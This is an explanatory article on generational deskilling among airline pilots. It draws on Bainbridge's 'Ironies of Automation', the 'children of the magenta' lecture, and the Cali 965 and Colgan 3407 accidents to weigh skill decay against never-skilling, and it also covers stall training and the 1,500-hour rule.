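# Airline pilots trained in automated cockpits as a test of generational deskilling

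## Cockpit automation and the idea of generational deskilling

Generational deskilling is the idea that people who enter a profession after part of its work has been automated will be less able to do that work unaided than their predecessors were at the same career stage. Airline flying provides one of the longest records for testing this idea. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a review for NASA, recounts how automation-assisted flight became routine soon after the Second World War. By the early 1980s, airlines were flying highly automated jets with only two pilots. Since the 1990s, people in the industry have worried that pilots trained on such aircraft can manage the automation but cannot fly without it. There is now a similar worry about doctors, programmers and others who supervise generative AI.

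How serious the worry is depends partly on how much flying the pilots still do.

### One flight from departure to landing

At the gate, the two pilots load the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds into the flight management computer. The computer tracks the aircraft's position along the route and, after takeoff, steers the autopilot from point to point. A map display shows the programmed route in magenta, which gave rise to the pilots' term "magenta line" and to the phrase "children of the magenta", from a 1997 lecture. Pilots call a cockpit with electronic screens linked to a flight management computer a glass cockpit. One pilot enters the data and the other checks it. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current guidance on how crews should control an aircraft's path, cites an industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of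 input and usage errors with these computers.

On the runway, one pilot, the "pilot flying", advances the thrust levers, and the autothrottle sets takeoff thrust. Later in the flight, it mostly holds a chosen speed. The pilot flying steers down the runway and raises the nose by hand, guided by the flight director, a cue on the main screen that shows which control inputs to make. The pilot needs some dexterity to follow the cue but doesn't have to work out much, because the aircraft has computed the inputs.

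Pilots turn on the autopilot a few hundred feet above the ground after takeoff, or a few thousand if they want to fly by hand for longer. It moves the flight controls to hold or follow a path the crew has set. The FAA's *Criteria for Operational Approval of Auto Flight Guidance Systems* (1997) accompanied a rule change that let crews engage it below 500 feet, so on many flights pilots can fly very little of the departure by hand.

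During climb and cruise, the autopilot makes the turns that the flight management computer supplies. Pilots of earlier airliners used charts and their position, airspeed and the wind to work out where the aircraft was heading, and before that a navigator did it. Automated navigation replaced the navigator, and better radios made the radio operator unnecessary. According to Billings, automating the aircraft's other systems then made it feasible to fly complex jets with two people instead of three.

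The computer calculates where to start the descent. Air traffic controllers often disrupt this plan, and the pilots then dial a new heading, altitude or speed into a panel for the autopilot to follow. On the final approach, the autopilot can track radio beams to the runway. The pilot flying usually disconnects it and lands by hand, although suitably equipped aircraft can land automatically at suitably equipped airports.

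The other pilot is always the "pilot monitoring", who watches the aircraft's path and systems, handles most radio calls and checklists, calls out any deviation, and takes over if the pilot flying does not correct it. The pilots can swap roles, but under FAA guidance one of them is always the pilot flying, even with the autopilot on, and both must know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it there by hand.

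Airline pilots do hand-fly, but on average for only a small part of the flight, usually just takeoff and landing. Even that overstates their practice, because the crew can switch the four systems on and off separately, and a pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the flight director on is still following computed instructions. In raw-data flying, both are off and the pilot flies by the basic instruments. This takes hand-flying skill (scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a path and speed) and cognitive flying skill (tracking position, knowing what comes next and diagnosing faults without the automation's help). Two pilots with the same hours of manual flight may therefore have practised very different things. The two kinds of skill also need not fade together, and a NASA test found that the cognitive kind fades first.

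### The stall

Several of the accidents that shaped this debate involved a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wing's angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. A stall can happen with the engines running normally. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* ties stalls directly to angle of attack rather than airspeed, but the two are related in practice because a slower wing needs a steeper angle to produce the same lift. Pilots should get a warning before a full stall, such as buffeting of the airframe or rattling of the control column by a device called a stick shaker.

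Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015) gives a sequence that the agency drew up with input from five manufacturers: the pilot disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle, pushes the nose down until the warnings stop, levels the wings, then sets whatever thrust is needed. Adding power does not replace lowering the nose, and on jets with engines under the wings, full thrust at low speed can push the nose further up. Even a correct recovery loses height, probably several thousand feet at cruising altitude.

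Pilots find it harder than it sounds to lower the nose in a stall. Some aircraft have a stick pusher, which does this by moving the control column forward. Most instructors report that pilots usually pull back against the pusher the first time they encounter it, whatever they learned in the classroom. Older training exercises stressed losing as little height as possible and applying full thrust immediately, and the FAA warns that some pilots may need to unlearn them. A botched stall recovery is therefore ambiguous evidence about automation, because the pilot may have lost the skill, never had it, or followed outdated training.

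### Bainbridge's argument

The theory behind the worry predates most glass cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge began by observing that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, typically watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

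Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The difference is largely a feel for how much to move a control and when, and this feel deteriorates most without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a novice again. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from clumsy handling. Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

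Taking over requires knowledge too. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. People mostly forget what they learn in a classroom if they don't practice it. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to form. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form it, but someone who has to take over in a hurry does not have that time.

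All of this concerns people who once had the skill. The paper makes the generational claim in a single sentence, in which Bainbridge reported "some concern" that automated plants, whose monitors were former manual operators, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have." On this view, the early years of automation look deceptively good because the first supervisors learned to do the job manually and can step in, and the problem appears only once they retire.

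Bainbridge offered this as a forecast, with no data or cited studies, whereas the point about novice and expert operators rested on several studies. The sentence appears in the passage about knowledge rather than the one about manual control, so a faithful version for pilots would be about cognitive flying skill at least as much as handling the controls.

The forecast applies only partly to pilots. A plant could hire an operator who had never run the process by hand, but airlines mostly do not hire pilots who have never flown by hand. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews a series of accidents in light of Bainbridge's 1983 argument. He notes that commercial pilots typically learn on simple aircraft without automation before moving up. They also continue to make takeoffs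 and landings. If newer pilots have failed to acquire a skill, it is more likely to be a specific one, such as flying a large jet on raw data through a busy arrival, than the basic ability to fly.

Two of Bainbridge's remedies, a short period of hands-on control in each shift and practice in a simulator, are also easier to apply in a cockpit than in many plants, although a simulator cannot prepare operators for faults that nobody has thought of. The simplest remedy, shutting the process down, is not possible in flight. Bainbridge's final irony, that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give their operators the least practice, applies to both settings.

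### Three hypotheses and their lookalikes

People who talk about pilots "losing their skills" often conflate three claims. Each can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs different evidence.

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. The clearest evidence for it would come from testing the same pilots twice, years apart, with the automation off. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare pilots who had similar training but different amounts of recent hand-flying. If skills have decayed, pilots with more recent practice should perform better, and a few refresher sessions should restore much of the lost skill.

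Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the task throughout training and early work. If this happened to pilots, the skill gap should already exist when they join the airline and should remain when pilots with the same recent practice are compared. Closing it should take something closer to first-time instruction than to a refresher. Testing for a generational gap requires giving the same test to cohorts at the same career stage, such as pilots with 1,500 hours in 1985 and pilots with 1,500 hours today. Comparing young first officers with old captains is not enough, because captains have more experience of everything. Few people kept the records needed to compare cohorts. A clear gap between them would establish generational deskilling but not its cause, since the newer pilots might have learned the skill well and then started to lose it sooner.

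The third claim is that either of these makes flying less safe, which is more than saying that pilots do worse in a simulator. A rough way to see the difference is to write the rate of accidents from failed takeovers as a product:

accidents per flight = takeovers needed per flight × share of takeovers that the crew fails

Automation can make flying safer even as pilots lose skill. In a hypothetical example, crews must take over on one flight in 10,000 and fail one time in 100, which causes one accident per million flights. Better automation then reduces takeovers to one flight in 100,000, but lost skill raises the crews' failure rate to three in 100. The accident rate falls to 0.3 per million flights, though it would have fallen to 0.1 per million if the crews had kept their skill.

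"Less safe" can mean less safe than in the past, or less safe than the same aircraft would be with better-practised crews. A rising accident rate would support the first claim, provided other causes had not changed, and a falling rate would refute only that claim. The second claim needs evidence that weaker or less-practised crews do worse when the automation fails. Billings found in 1991 that US accident rates had stayed level or declined over ten years of two-pilot automated jets, which was reassuring about the overall system but provided little evidence about the pilots' skills. A growing share of accidents due to poor handling is not enough either, since that share will grow if other kinds of accident become rarer.

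A lapse of attention can also look like lost skill after a crash. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Strauch describes a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam in 2009 with 144 knots selected. The autothrottle malfunctioned, and the crew let the speed fall to 107 knots, too slow to stay in the air. Pilots who can hold a speed well by hand can still fail to monitor it. Strauch also describes a DC-10 that ran off a runway in New York in 1984 after touching down about 30 knots too fast. Its crew had also relied on a faulty autothrottle. Those pilots can hardly have started their careers in glass cockpits, which had only just entered service, so a generational change is not needed to explain the error.

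Pilots can also misunderstand how the automation works. Billings identified accidents in which the automation operated as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. In a crash near Cali, Colombia, the captain of a Boeing 757 reprogrammed the flight management computer to fly direct to a beacon, without realising that this deleted the points in between. The crew then searched the computer for one of the deleted points, and the aircraft hit a mountain. More practice at flying by hand would not have helped them work out what had been deleted. But misunderstanding the automation may not fully explain the accident, because Strauch thinks that a crew in a less automated aircraft would quite likely have noticed where they were heading, and tracking position is a cognitive flying skill.

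*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on what generative AI can learn from aviation, also treats vigilance and deskilling as separate problems, and adds a third, excessive trust in the machine. In the cockpit, that trust can appear as automation dependency, in which a pilot keeps using the automation when it would be safer to fly by hand or use a simpler level of automation. A pilot might do this out of misplaced confidence in the system or justified doubt about their own flying, and the two look the same to an observer. These problems need different remedies. A low-speed alarm can rescue an inattentive pilot who knows how to fly, but it does much less for one who does not.

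Finally, some pilots were weak to begin with. Strauch recounts the 1994 crash of a Jetstream 41, a small turboprop, on approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed the qualifying flight test for first officer and later the one for captain, passing each on the second attempt. At another airline, only about 2% of pilots failed such tests. The captain habitually let the autopilot fly the path on instrument approaches, which hid the weakness. But the aircraft had no automatic speed control, and in cloud and light snow it slowed until it stalled. The captain had first used cockpit automation on the Jetstream 41, so automation had not caused the weakness.

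## The 1997 "children of the magenta" lecture

Captain Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines instructor, coined the phrase "children of the magenta" in an April 1997 lecture to working airline pilots. He complained that they kept reprogramming the computer when they should have been flying. The phrase has since changed meaning, and now usually refers to pilots, often young ones, who can manage a cockpit's computers but cannot fly well without them.

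The fullest account of the lecture's origins is *Stepping down in automation*, an Air Facts article by John Bone, who flew the Boeing 757 for 18 years. In 1996 the airline asked Vanderburgh to address a run of accidents, incidents and rule violations that seemed to come from "automation dependency", a term Bone thinks was new. Bone does not link the request to a particular accident, but the airline had lost a 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.

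### The Cali accident

Flight 965 left Miami for Cali about two hours late on December 20, 1995, and hit a mountain that night. Four of the 163 people aboard survived. Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the last few minutes of the flight from the cockpit recordings and the memory of the flight management computer.

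The captain first made a "direct to" entry, which deleted points including Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach began. The controller then offered a straight-in landing on a different runway from the one the crew had programmed, and the crew accepted in about four seconds. The change would save time, but they now had to find another chart, set up another approach and descend faster, and they passed Tulua without noticing.

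The new approach led to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The paper chart labelled Rozo "R", but when one of the pilots typed R, the computer listed 12 beacons, nearest first, and Rozo was not among them. Colombia had assigned the letter to two beacons, and the database could not hold duplicates, so its supplier had given R to Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, and filed Rozo under its full name. The pilot chose the top entry, Romeo, some 130 miles away. He executed the change without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval, both of which the airline required.

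Investigators repeated the entry in a simulator. A dashed white line ran off the map to the east-northeast and turned solid magenta when they executed the command. On the night of the accident, the aircraft followed that line towards the mountains, still descending. More than a minute later the pilots turned back towards the runway, but by then high ground was in the way. The captain was still searching the computer for Tulua, which was behind them.

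A ground-proximity alarm sounded about 12 seconds before the end of the recording. The first officer promptly pulled up, but neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes, wing panels they had extended to descend faster. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from US accident investigators, estimates that retracting them one second into the manoeuvre would have taken the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it struck, perhaps high enough to clear the ridge.

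Little of this looks like a loss of hand-flying skill. The first officer followed the airline's escape procedure, which did not mention speedbrakes. The NTSB thought a steadier pull would have gained more height, but it blamed the lack of an instrument showing the wing's angle of attack.

Aeronautica Civil suspected a loss of cognitive flying skill. It argued that pilots who navigate only by the map display can, over time, lose the ability to tell quickly that a beacon is behind them, and that this partly explained the crew's search for Tulua. It also listed the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation among the probable causes. The lost ability is a plausible inference, but the map showed beacons behind the aircraft only if a pilot asked for them, so it could also have misled a crew with well-practised navigation skills. Investigators could not check how well either pilot had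 navigated before because the airline kept only pass/fail training records.

Never-skilling is a much worse fit. The captain, aged 57, had flown fighters and four-engined transports for the US Air Force before joining the airline in 1969. The first officer, aged 39, had flown F-4 fighters and been an Air Force instructor. Each had roughly 2,300 hours on the 757 and the similar 767, about a sixth of the captain's total flying hours. Their colleagues considered both proficient with the computer.

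American had already told its pilots to turn the computer off if it confused them. In 1992, a Thai Airways Airbus had hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were working at its computer. American used that accident in a recurrent course that reached over 95% of its pilots, probably including the Cali crew. Aeronautica Civil concluded that such advice is not enough, because pilots who have lost track of where they are may not realise it.

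### What Vanderburgh taught

Vanderburgh divided cockpit automation into three levels. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand. At the middle level, the pilot dials a heading, speed or rate of descent into a panel, and the autopilot follows it briefly. At the highest, the flight management computer steers the autopilot, sometimes for hours. One of his slides defined an automation-dependent pilot as one who fails to choose the right level for the task and loses track of the situation, often after becoming overloaded, and did not mention poor aircraft handling.

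His rule was to step down a level when things go wrong or get complicated. Air Facts gives the example of a controller who changes the route while the computer is managing a descent. The pilot should first dial in a rate of descent, and perhaps a heading, so that the aircraft is doing something predictable, and only then type in the new route. If the controller changes the runway at the last minute and the airport is in sight, the pilot should go straight to the lowest level and fly.

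The best-remembered story from the lecture is about a near-collision. According to AVweb's *Masters of the Magenta Line*, an article by a flight instructor, Vanderburgh watched a simulator trainee use the flight management system to try to avoid another aircraft. Sarah Deener of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association recalls him describing a pilot who responded to a traffic conflict with the autopilot's vertical speed mode (Deener, in *Magenta line*). These may be two versions of the same story. In both, the pilot pressed buttons when moving the controls would have changed the aircraft's path at once. Vanderburgh blamed the training, and AVweb quotes his reaction: "I am so sorry, I didn't mean to make you like this!"

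On another slide, which the software blog post *Children of the Magenta* (2013) quotes, the lecturer warned that crews were returning to the autopilot to rescue a deteriorating situation, and that neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle can recover an aircraft from a critical attitude.

Vanderburgh's group attributed 68% of the accidents, incidents and violations it analysed to mismanaged automation. Bone's article does not give the number of cases or explain how the group classified them. The figure covers any misuse of the automation, including typing errors, so it cannot show how many of the pilots, if any, had lost the ability to fly by hand.

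Vanderburgh's step-down rule relies on the skill that "children of the magenta" now supposedly lack, because it only makes sense if hand-flying is the easier option. It probably was for someone with years on an older jet, but a pilot who had never learned to hand-fly a jet properly would be taking on more work at the worst moment. Deener similarly argues that a private pilot with little instrument training who accidentally flies into cloud may be better off stepping up to the autopilot.

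The rule was also a way to reduce workload, a different goal from keeping skills in practice. In a comment on the Air Facts article, an airline pilot with 24,000 hours objected that only raw-data flying should count as the lowest level of automation, because nothing else exercises the instrument scan.

### Who was in the room

The best evidence about the audience is another reader's comment on Bone's 2020 article. The commenter, who says he was Vanderburgh's junior partner in the classes, recalls presenting to pilots from American and its regional affiliate, American Eagle. By the time of his comment, he wrote, they were "just now reaching the end" of their airline careers. US airline pilots must retire at 65, so a pilot retiring in 2020 would have been about 42 at the time of the lecture and 28 when the 757 entered service in 1983. Many in the room would have been older. Most had probably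 learned to fly, and often flown for a living, before they saw a glass cockpit.

One reader's memory is weak evidence, but other details support the same conclusion. AVweb quotes Vanderburgh as saying "We have become children of the magenta", including himself. In the forum thread *Children of Magenta*, an anonymous pilot who joined American in 1991 recalls that the 757 and 767 fleets concentrated on programming the computer before the Cali crash, and that afterward the chief pilot told crews to "turn the magic off" and fly if they needed to. If that is right, experienced pilots had picked up the habit at work, partly because their employer encouraged it.

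Automation dependency of this kind need not involve any skill decay.

### What pilots had already told researchers

Pilots had been worrying about their skills since the first glass cockpits arrived. For a NASA study, *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, Curry (1985) surveyed about 100 Boeing 767 pilots at three airlines in 1983. Some 87% agreed that they hand-flew part of every trip to keep their skills up, and about 80% agreed that pilots who overused automation would fly worse. Fewer were concerned about their own skills (63%). Curry suspected that some of the rest weren't worried because they hand-flew a lot.

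Curry found no sign of lost skill, but this is weak evidence that pilots had kept their skills. The study used questionnaires, interviews and cockpit rides but no flying test, and the aircraft had only just entered service. The pilots also usually kept the flight director on when they flew by hand.

The same report describes an earlier episode that is better evidence of skill decay. Some airlines had promoted first officers from highly automated wide-body jets to captain on smaller, less automated jets, and more of them failed the transition than expected. The failure rate fell once pilots began preparing by flying the wide-body by hand more. This fits skill decay, since a little practice seems to have restored the skill. However, Curry gives no figures, and moving up to captain is difficult in itself.

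Curry also anticipated Vanderburgh's advice by twelve years. On about 40 flight segments, the NASA observer often saw the automation do something the pilot did not want. A few pilots switched the autopilot off and flew by hand while they sorted it out. In at least six cases, the pilot flying kept changing modes or settings, which either did not help immediately or made matters worse. Curry recommended training many pilots to "turn it off" instead of trying to program their way out. These pilots were new to the 767, so they are unlikely to have lost their flying skills through years of relying on its automation.

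Earl Wiener, a University of Miami researcher, then studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reports that the crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's separate summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, says that such cockpits demand less physical work but a great deal of planning and monitoring, and that many pilots feared becoming complacent, which is a worry about attention more than skill.

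Pilots' fear of losing manual skill seems to have faded with familiarity. Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991), by the retired United captain Harry Orlady, compares two rounds of interviews about four years apart. Interviewers asked pilots whether keeping up manual skills was more of a problem on automated aircraft than on others they had flown. Most said yes in the first round, but four out of five in the second said it was not a problem. We can't tell from the interviews whether the pilots had learned to keep in practice or had stopped noticing the problem. Both rounds also drew on pilots who had filed incident reports and may not be typical.

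A later survey at one US airline came close to testing whether pilots follow the step-down rule. In AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana reports that 69% of 273 pilots were very confident that they could turn everything off and hand-fly in any weather. But only 40% said they switched the automation off more than 60% of the time when they had fallen behind the aircraft with the autopilot on. Some of the others may have stepped down to the middle level, which the question did not cover separately. Still, lack of confidence does not seem to be the main reason pilots keep using the automation.

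### How the phrase came to describe a generation

The worry about generational deskilling is older than the lecture. Bainbridge forecast the problem in 1983, and in 1991 Orlady warned about pilots with few flight hours who had never had the chance to develop manual skills, let alone maintain them. People began using Vanderburgh's phrase for this worry later, as the video of the lecture spread beyond its original audience.

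The phrase spread from airline captains to beginners partly through private flying. *Children of the Magenta Line* (2011), a blog post, urged fellow private pilots to watch the video and hear "GPS" whenever Vanderburgh said "FMC", the flight management computer. Glass panels were by then common in small training aircraft, so students could encounter the magenta line in their first lessons. Nearly 20 years after the lecture, AVweb wrote that history suggests students who learn in such aircraft will become children of the magenta, though they need not.

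In 2014, William Langewiesche's Vanity Fair article "The Human Factor", about the loss of Air France 447, and Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage* brought general readers the broader argument that automation erodes pilots' ability to fly by hand. Carr extends the argument to other professions. Deener, writing more than 25 years after the lecture, notes that pilots sometimes use "children of the magenta" as an insult, to contrast "real pilots" with "kids these days".

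One Boeing 737 pilot, commenting on the Air Facts article, uses "children of the magenta" in both senses. The pilot says that today's experienced captains are the real children of the magenta from Vanderburgh's time, while new first officers handle the computer easily but lack the fundamentals of flying. The claim about first officers is one of never-skilling, and it rests on one pilot's impression. The instructor writing in AVweb has a different impression, that converting an experienced pilot to a highly automated light aircraft is harder than training a beginner in one from the start.

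## Colgan Air 3407: a stall on approach in 2009

On the night of February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground. The accident raised worries that first officers were poorly prepared, and Congress responded with a law that requires most new airline first officers to have about 1,500 flight hours, although both Colgan pilots already had more than that.

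### The last minute of the flight

The aircraft was a Bombardier Q400 flying from Newark under the Continental Connection name. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) traces part of the trouble to a switch that raises the stall warning speed by about 15 knots, because ice can make a wing stall at a higher speed. Pilots who turn it on must fly the approach about 20 knots faster, or they will set off the warning. The captain, who was the pilot flying, would have turned it on during the climb. But when the first officer requested landing speeds by datalink, she left out the keyword "icing" and received 118 knots instead of 138. The captain did not question the figure, so the crew planned to land at a speed that would trigger the warning.

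Pilots may talk only about the flight below 10,000 feet, but these two chatted there for about three minutes, partly about how little ice the first officer had seen before she joined Colgan. The captain then had to slow down quickly. With the autopilot holding 2,300 feet, he cut the power to near idle and lowered the landing gear. The Q400 has no autothrottle, so the power would stay there until he moved the levers. As the speed fell from about 180 knots, the autopilot held the altitude by raising the nose from 3° to 9°. A red and black bar marking the stall-warning speed rose on the airspeed display for 18 seconds, and neither pilot reacted.

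At 131 knots the stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft was not close to stalling, because the switch had given the crew a margin of 20 to 22 knots. Within a second, the captain pulled back on the control column with 37 pounds of force. He also added power, but less than full power. The pull stalled the wing at about 125 knots. The stick pusher pushed the nose down three times, and he pulled against it each time, finally with 160 pounds of force. The first officer retracted the flaps without waiting for the captain's command, which raised the stall speed further. The recording ended 27 seconds after the warning began.

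The NTSB found that ice had barely affected the aircraft's performance. It gave the probable cause as "the captain's inappropriate response to the activation of the stick shaker", which led to the stall. It listed four contributing factors: the crew did not monitor their airspeed against the rising low-speed bar, they broke the rule against nonessential conversation, the captain managed the flight poorly, and Colgan's procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions were inadequate.

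### The two pilots

The captain, aged 47, had 3,379 flight hours, but only 111 on the Q400. He failed four FAA flight tests on the first attempt and passed each on the second: for his instrument rating in 1991, for two commercial certificates in 2002 and 2004, and for his airline transport pilot certificate in 2007. He told Colgan about only one of the three failures that came before it hired him. He also did badly in a routine check at Colgan in 2006. The airline retrained him on whatever he had failed but never reviewed his record as a whole.

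The first officer was 24 and had 2,244 flight hours, 774 of them on the Q400. She had been a flight instructor in Arizona and had failed one test, for her instructor certificate, because of her teaching rather than her flying. Colleagues thought well of her, and some captains said she was good enough to be a captain.

Both pilots were probably tired. The captain lived in Florida and the first officer near Seattle, and neither had a place to stay in Newark. The captain apparently spent the night before the accident in the airline's crew room, where he logged on to a computer at 3:10 a.m. He had been awake for at least 15 hours when the aircraft crashed. The first officer had travelled overnight on two cargo flights. She slept on those flights and in the crew room. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had likely impaired both pilots but could not tell how much. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted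 to list fatigue as a contributing factor but lost the vote two to one.

### Did automation cause the weakness?

Both pilots started in small Pipers and Cessnas rather than learning to fly by managing a computer, and the captain earned his first certificate in 1990. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying. He had failed to acquire a skill, but this was not never-skilling in the sense used here, because automation had not been doing the flying for him. In 2002 he failed on takeoffs, landings and basic manoeuvres in a single-engined Cessna.

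Skill decay is also a poor explanation. In 2004 and 2005 the captain attended a Florida academy that placed trainees as first officers at a small airline. His instructors there recorded speeds 10 knots too low, repeated altitude deviations and an unsatisfactory approach to a stall. So he had these weaknesses before Colgan hired him, and his later instructors mostly thought he was improving. We can't rule out some decline, because Colgan destroyed its detailed training forms after entering the results in a computer.

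Automation may still have helped hide the problem. The NTSB noted that the captain had relied heavily on the autopilot to stabilise the aircraft. It also cited the 1994 Jetstream crash near Columbus as a related accident, where the autopilot had similarly hidden a captain's weakness.

### Monitoring, hand-flying or surprise

Another Colgan flight is close to a controlled comparison. On March 10, 2009, less than a month after the accident, a Q400 was approaching Burlington, Vermont, at night. Like the crew of Flight 3407, its pilots had set landing speeds for a wing without ice while leaving the switch on, and they did not notice that they were nearing the stall warning. The stick shaker activated at 130 to 135 knots. The captain lowered the nose and added power, the shaking stopped within five seconds, and the aircraft landed normally.

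The pilot of the other Colgan flight had been flying by hand, so pilots could make the Buffalo crew's monitoring error without an autopilot to make them complacent. An Asiana crew similarly lost track of their speed on a visual approach in 2013. The two Colgan crews differed in how they responded to the warning.

Recovering from the stall near Buffalo required little hand-flying skill, so a lack of that skill alone does not explain the captain's failure. NTSB investigators watched pilots in a simulator recover with modest control movements and lose at most 50 feet. The captain moved the column in the wrong direction, which the NTSB attributed to "startle and confusion". It noted that he never called out the stall or silenced the autopilot's disconnect horn.

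The difference between the Burlington and Buffalo flights could reflect skill, familiarity with the aircraft or surprise, and one pair of events can't separate them. The Burlington captain had 800 to 1,000 hours on the Q400 and was already flying by hand when the warning sounded. The Buffalo captain had to take over from the autopilot at that moment, and this is where automation contributed most to the accident. The autopilot gave him no feel for the falling speed through the controls and then disconnected without notice, though a better-practised pilot might well have coped.

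### What stall training had taught

Colgan's training did little to prepare the captain for an unexpected stall. Its pilots practised recovering at the first warning of a stall, but not from a full stall. They knew the exercise was coming and flew it by hand, so they never experienced the autopilot disconnecting as the warning went off. They also did not practise with the icing switch on. Most of the Colgan pilots investigators interviewed had never been given a demonstration of the stick pusher. One instructor who did demonstrate it said about 75% of pilots tried to override it.

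The exercise also wrongly required pilots to hold their altitude as they added power. Some Colgan examiners failed anyone who strayed by more than 100 feet, although the FAA's test standard had since changed to "minimal" loss of altitude. The captain's previous airline had gone further, telling pilots in its written procedure "DO NOT lower or allow the nose to fall" during the recovery. Keeping the nose up can work before the wing has stalled, when engine power is often enough to regain speed, but not afterwards.

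Still, nobody had taught the captain to pull back hard on the column. Colgan's recovery procedure called for balancing forward and backward pressure, and the NTSB thought the crew would have recovered if they had applied their training properly. The Burlington captain, who worked for the same airline, lowered the nose. The emphasis on altitude probably made it harder for the Buffalo captain to push forward, particularly once the wing had stalled, but it does not fully explain why he first pulled back.

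Another possible explanation is a winter-flying video that both pilots had seen. It described tail stalls caused by ice, which pilots correct by pulling back and retracting the flaps. Between them, the two pilots did both, although the Q400 was not susceptible to tail stalls. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately treating a tail stall, because the symptoms were absent and he had never practised the procedure. It did not determine whether the first officer was trying to treat one.

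Pilots had made the captain's mistake in aircraft that long predate the glass cockpit. In 1996, the crew of a DC-8 stalled the jet during a test flight over Virginia. They added power but did not push the nose down, and they crashed.

Of the reforms that followed the accident, the changes to stall training address the captain's error most directly. The NTSB asked the FAA to require practice in full, unexpected stalls that begin with the autopilot disconnecting, demonstrations of the stick pusher, and simulators realistic enough for both. Colgan had already introduced less predictable stall exercises and a stick pusher demonstration in the months after the crash. The FAA's guidance now prioritizes lowering the nose over limiting altitude loss, and a November 2013 rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train their pilots in full stalls.

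### The 1,500-hour rule

The best-known reform raised the experience required of first officers. The NTSB did not include a minimum number of flight hours in its 25 new recommendations. But the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours when Colgan hired her, and Flight Safety Foundation recounts that members of Congress cited this when they voted for the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010. The FAA put the new requirement into effect in August 2013 through its *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013). First officers now need an airline transport pilot certificate, which previously only captains had to hold.

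On the standard route, a pilot must be at least 23 and have 1,500 flight hours. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) describes the exceptions, which let military pilots qualify with 750 hours and give graduates of approved aviation courses a smaller reduction. Candidates must also take a course covering aerodynamics, weather and cockpit teamwork.

The rule would have made little difference to the first officer, who was only 30 hours short when Colgan hired her with 1,470. It would have delayed the captain, whom Colgan hired with 618. But by the night of the accident he held the required certificate and had more than twice the required hours, and he still had the weaknesses his instructors had recorded years earlier.

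Total hours are a poor measure of these skills because they record little about what the pilot was doing. An hour of watching a student circle an airfield in sunshine counts the same as an hour of flying by hand through cloud. Only six of the first officer's 1,470 hours were in actual instrument conditions, and she said she had never seen ice before her first flights with Colgan. Experience in small aircraft can also teach habits that do not transfer to larger ones. Her former supervisor estimated that she had taught or performed between 600 and 1,000 stall recoveries in a light Piper, where she would retract the flaps herself. The NTSB listed this as one possible reason she retracted the flaps near Buffalo. If so, the kind of experience the law now requires made the situation worse.

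Some airline managers shared these doubts. A Colgan vice president told investigators that a pilot with 250 to 300 hours at an airline was a more appealing candidate than one with 1,500 hours in private aircraft.

Research on the rule has mostly looked at how new pilots do in training. At US regional airlines, pilots who arrived with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training than those with more, and recent graduates needed less than those who had graduated earlier. The low-hour group had better training behind it, because after 2013 a pilot could generally get in with fewer than 1,500 hours only through the military or an approved course, so the comparison does not show that flying makes pilots worse. Researchers also found that the long gap between earning a licence and joining an airline eroded the benefits of a good education, which would be a form of skill decay caused by the rule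 itself. However, doing well in training does not guarantee that a pilot will fly safely for years afterwards.

In 50 major US airline accidents from 1991 to 2010, only two first officers had fewer than 1,500 flight hours, and pilot performance was not a cause in either case. This is weak evidence against the 1,500-hour rule, because the count does not show how many first officers with so few hours were flying at the time.

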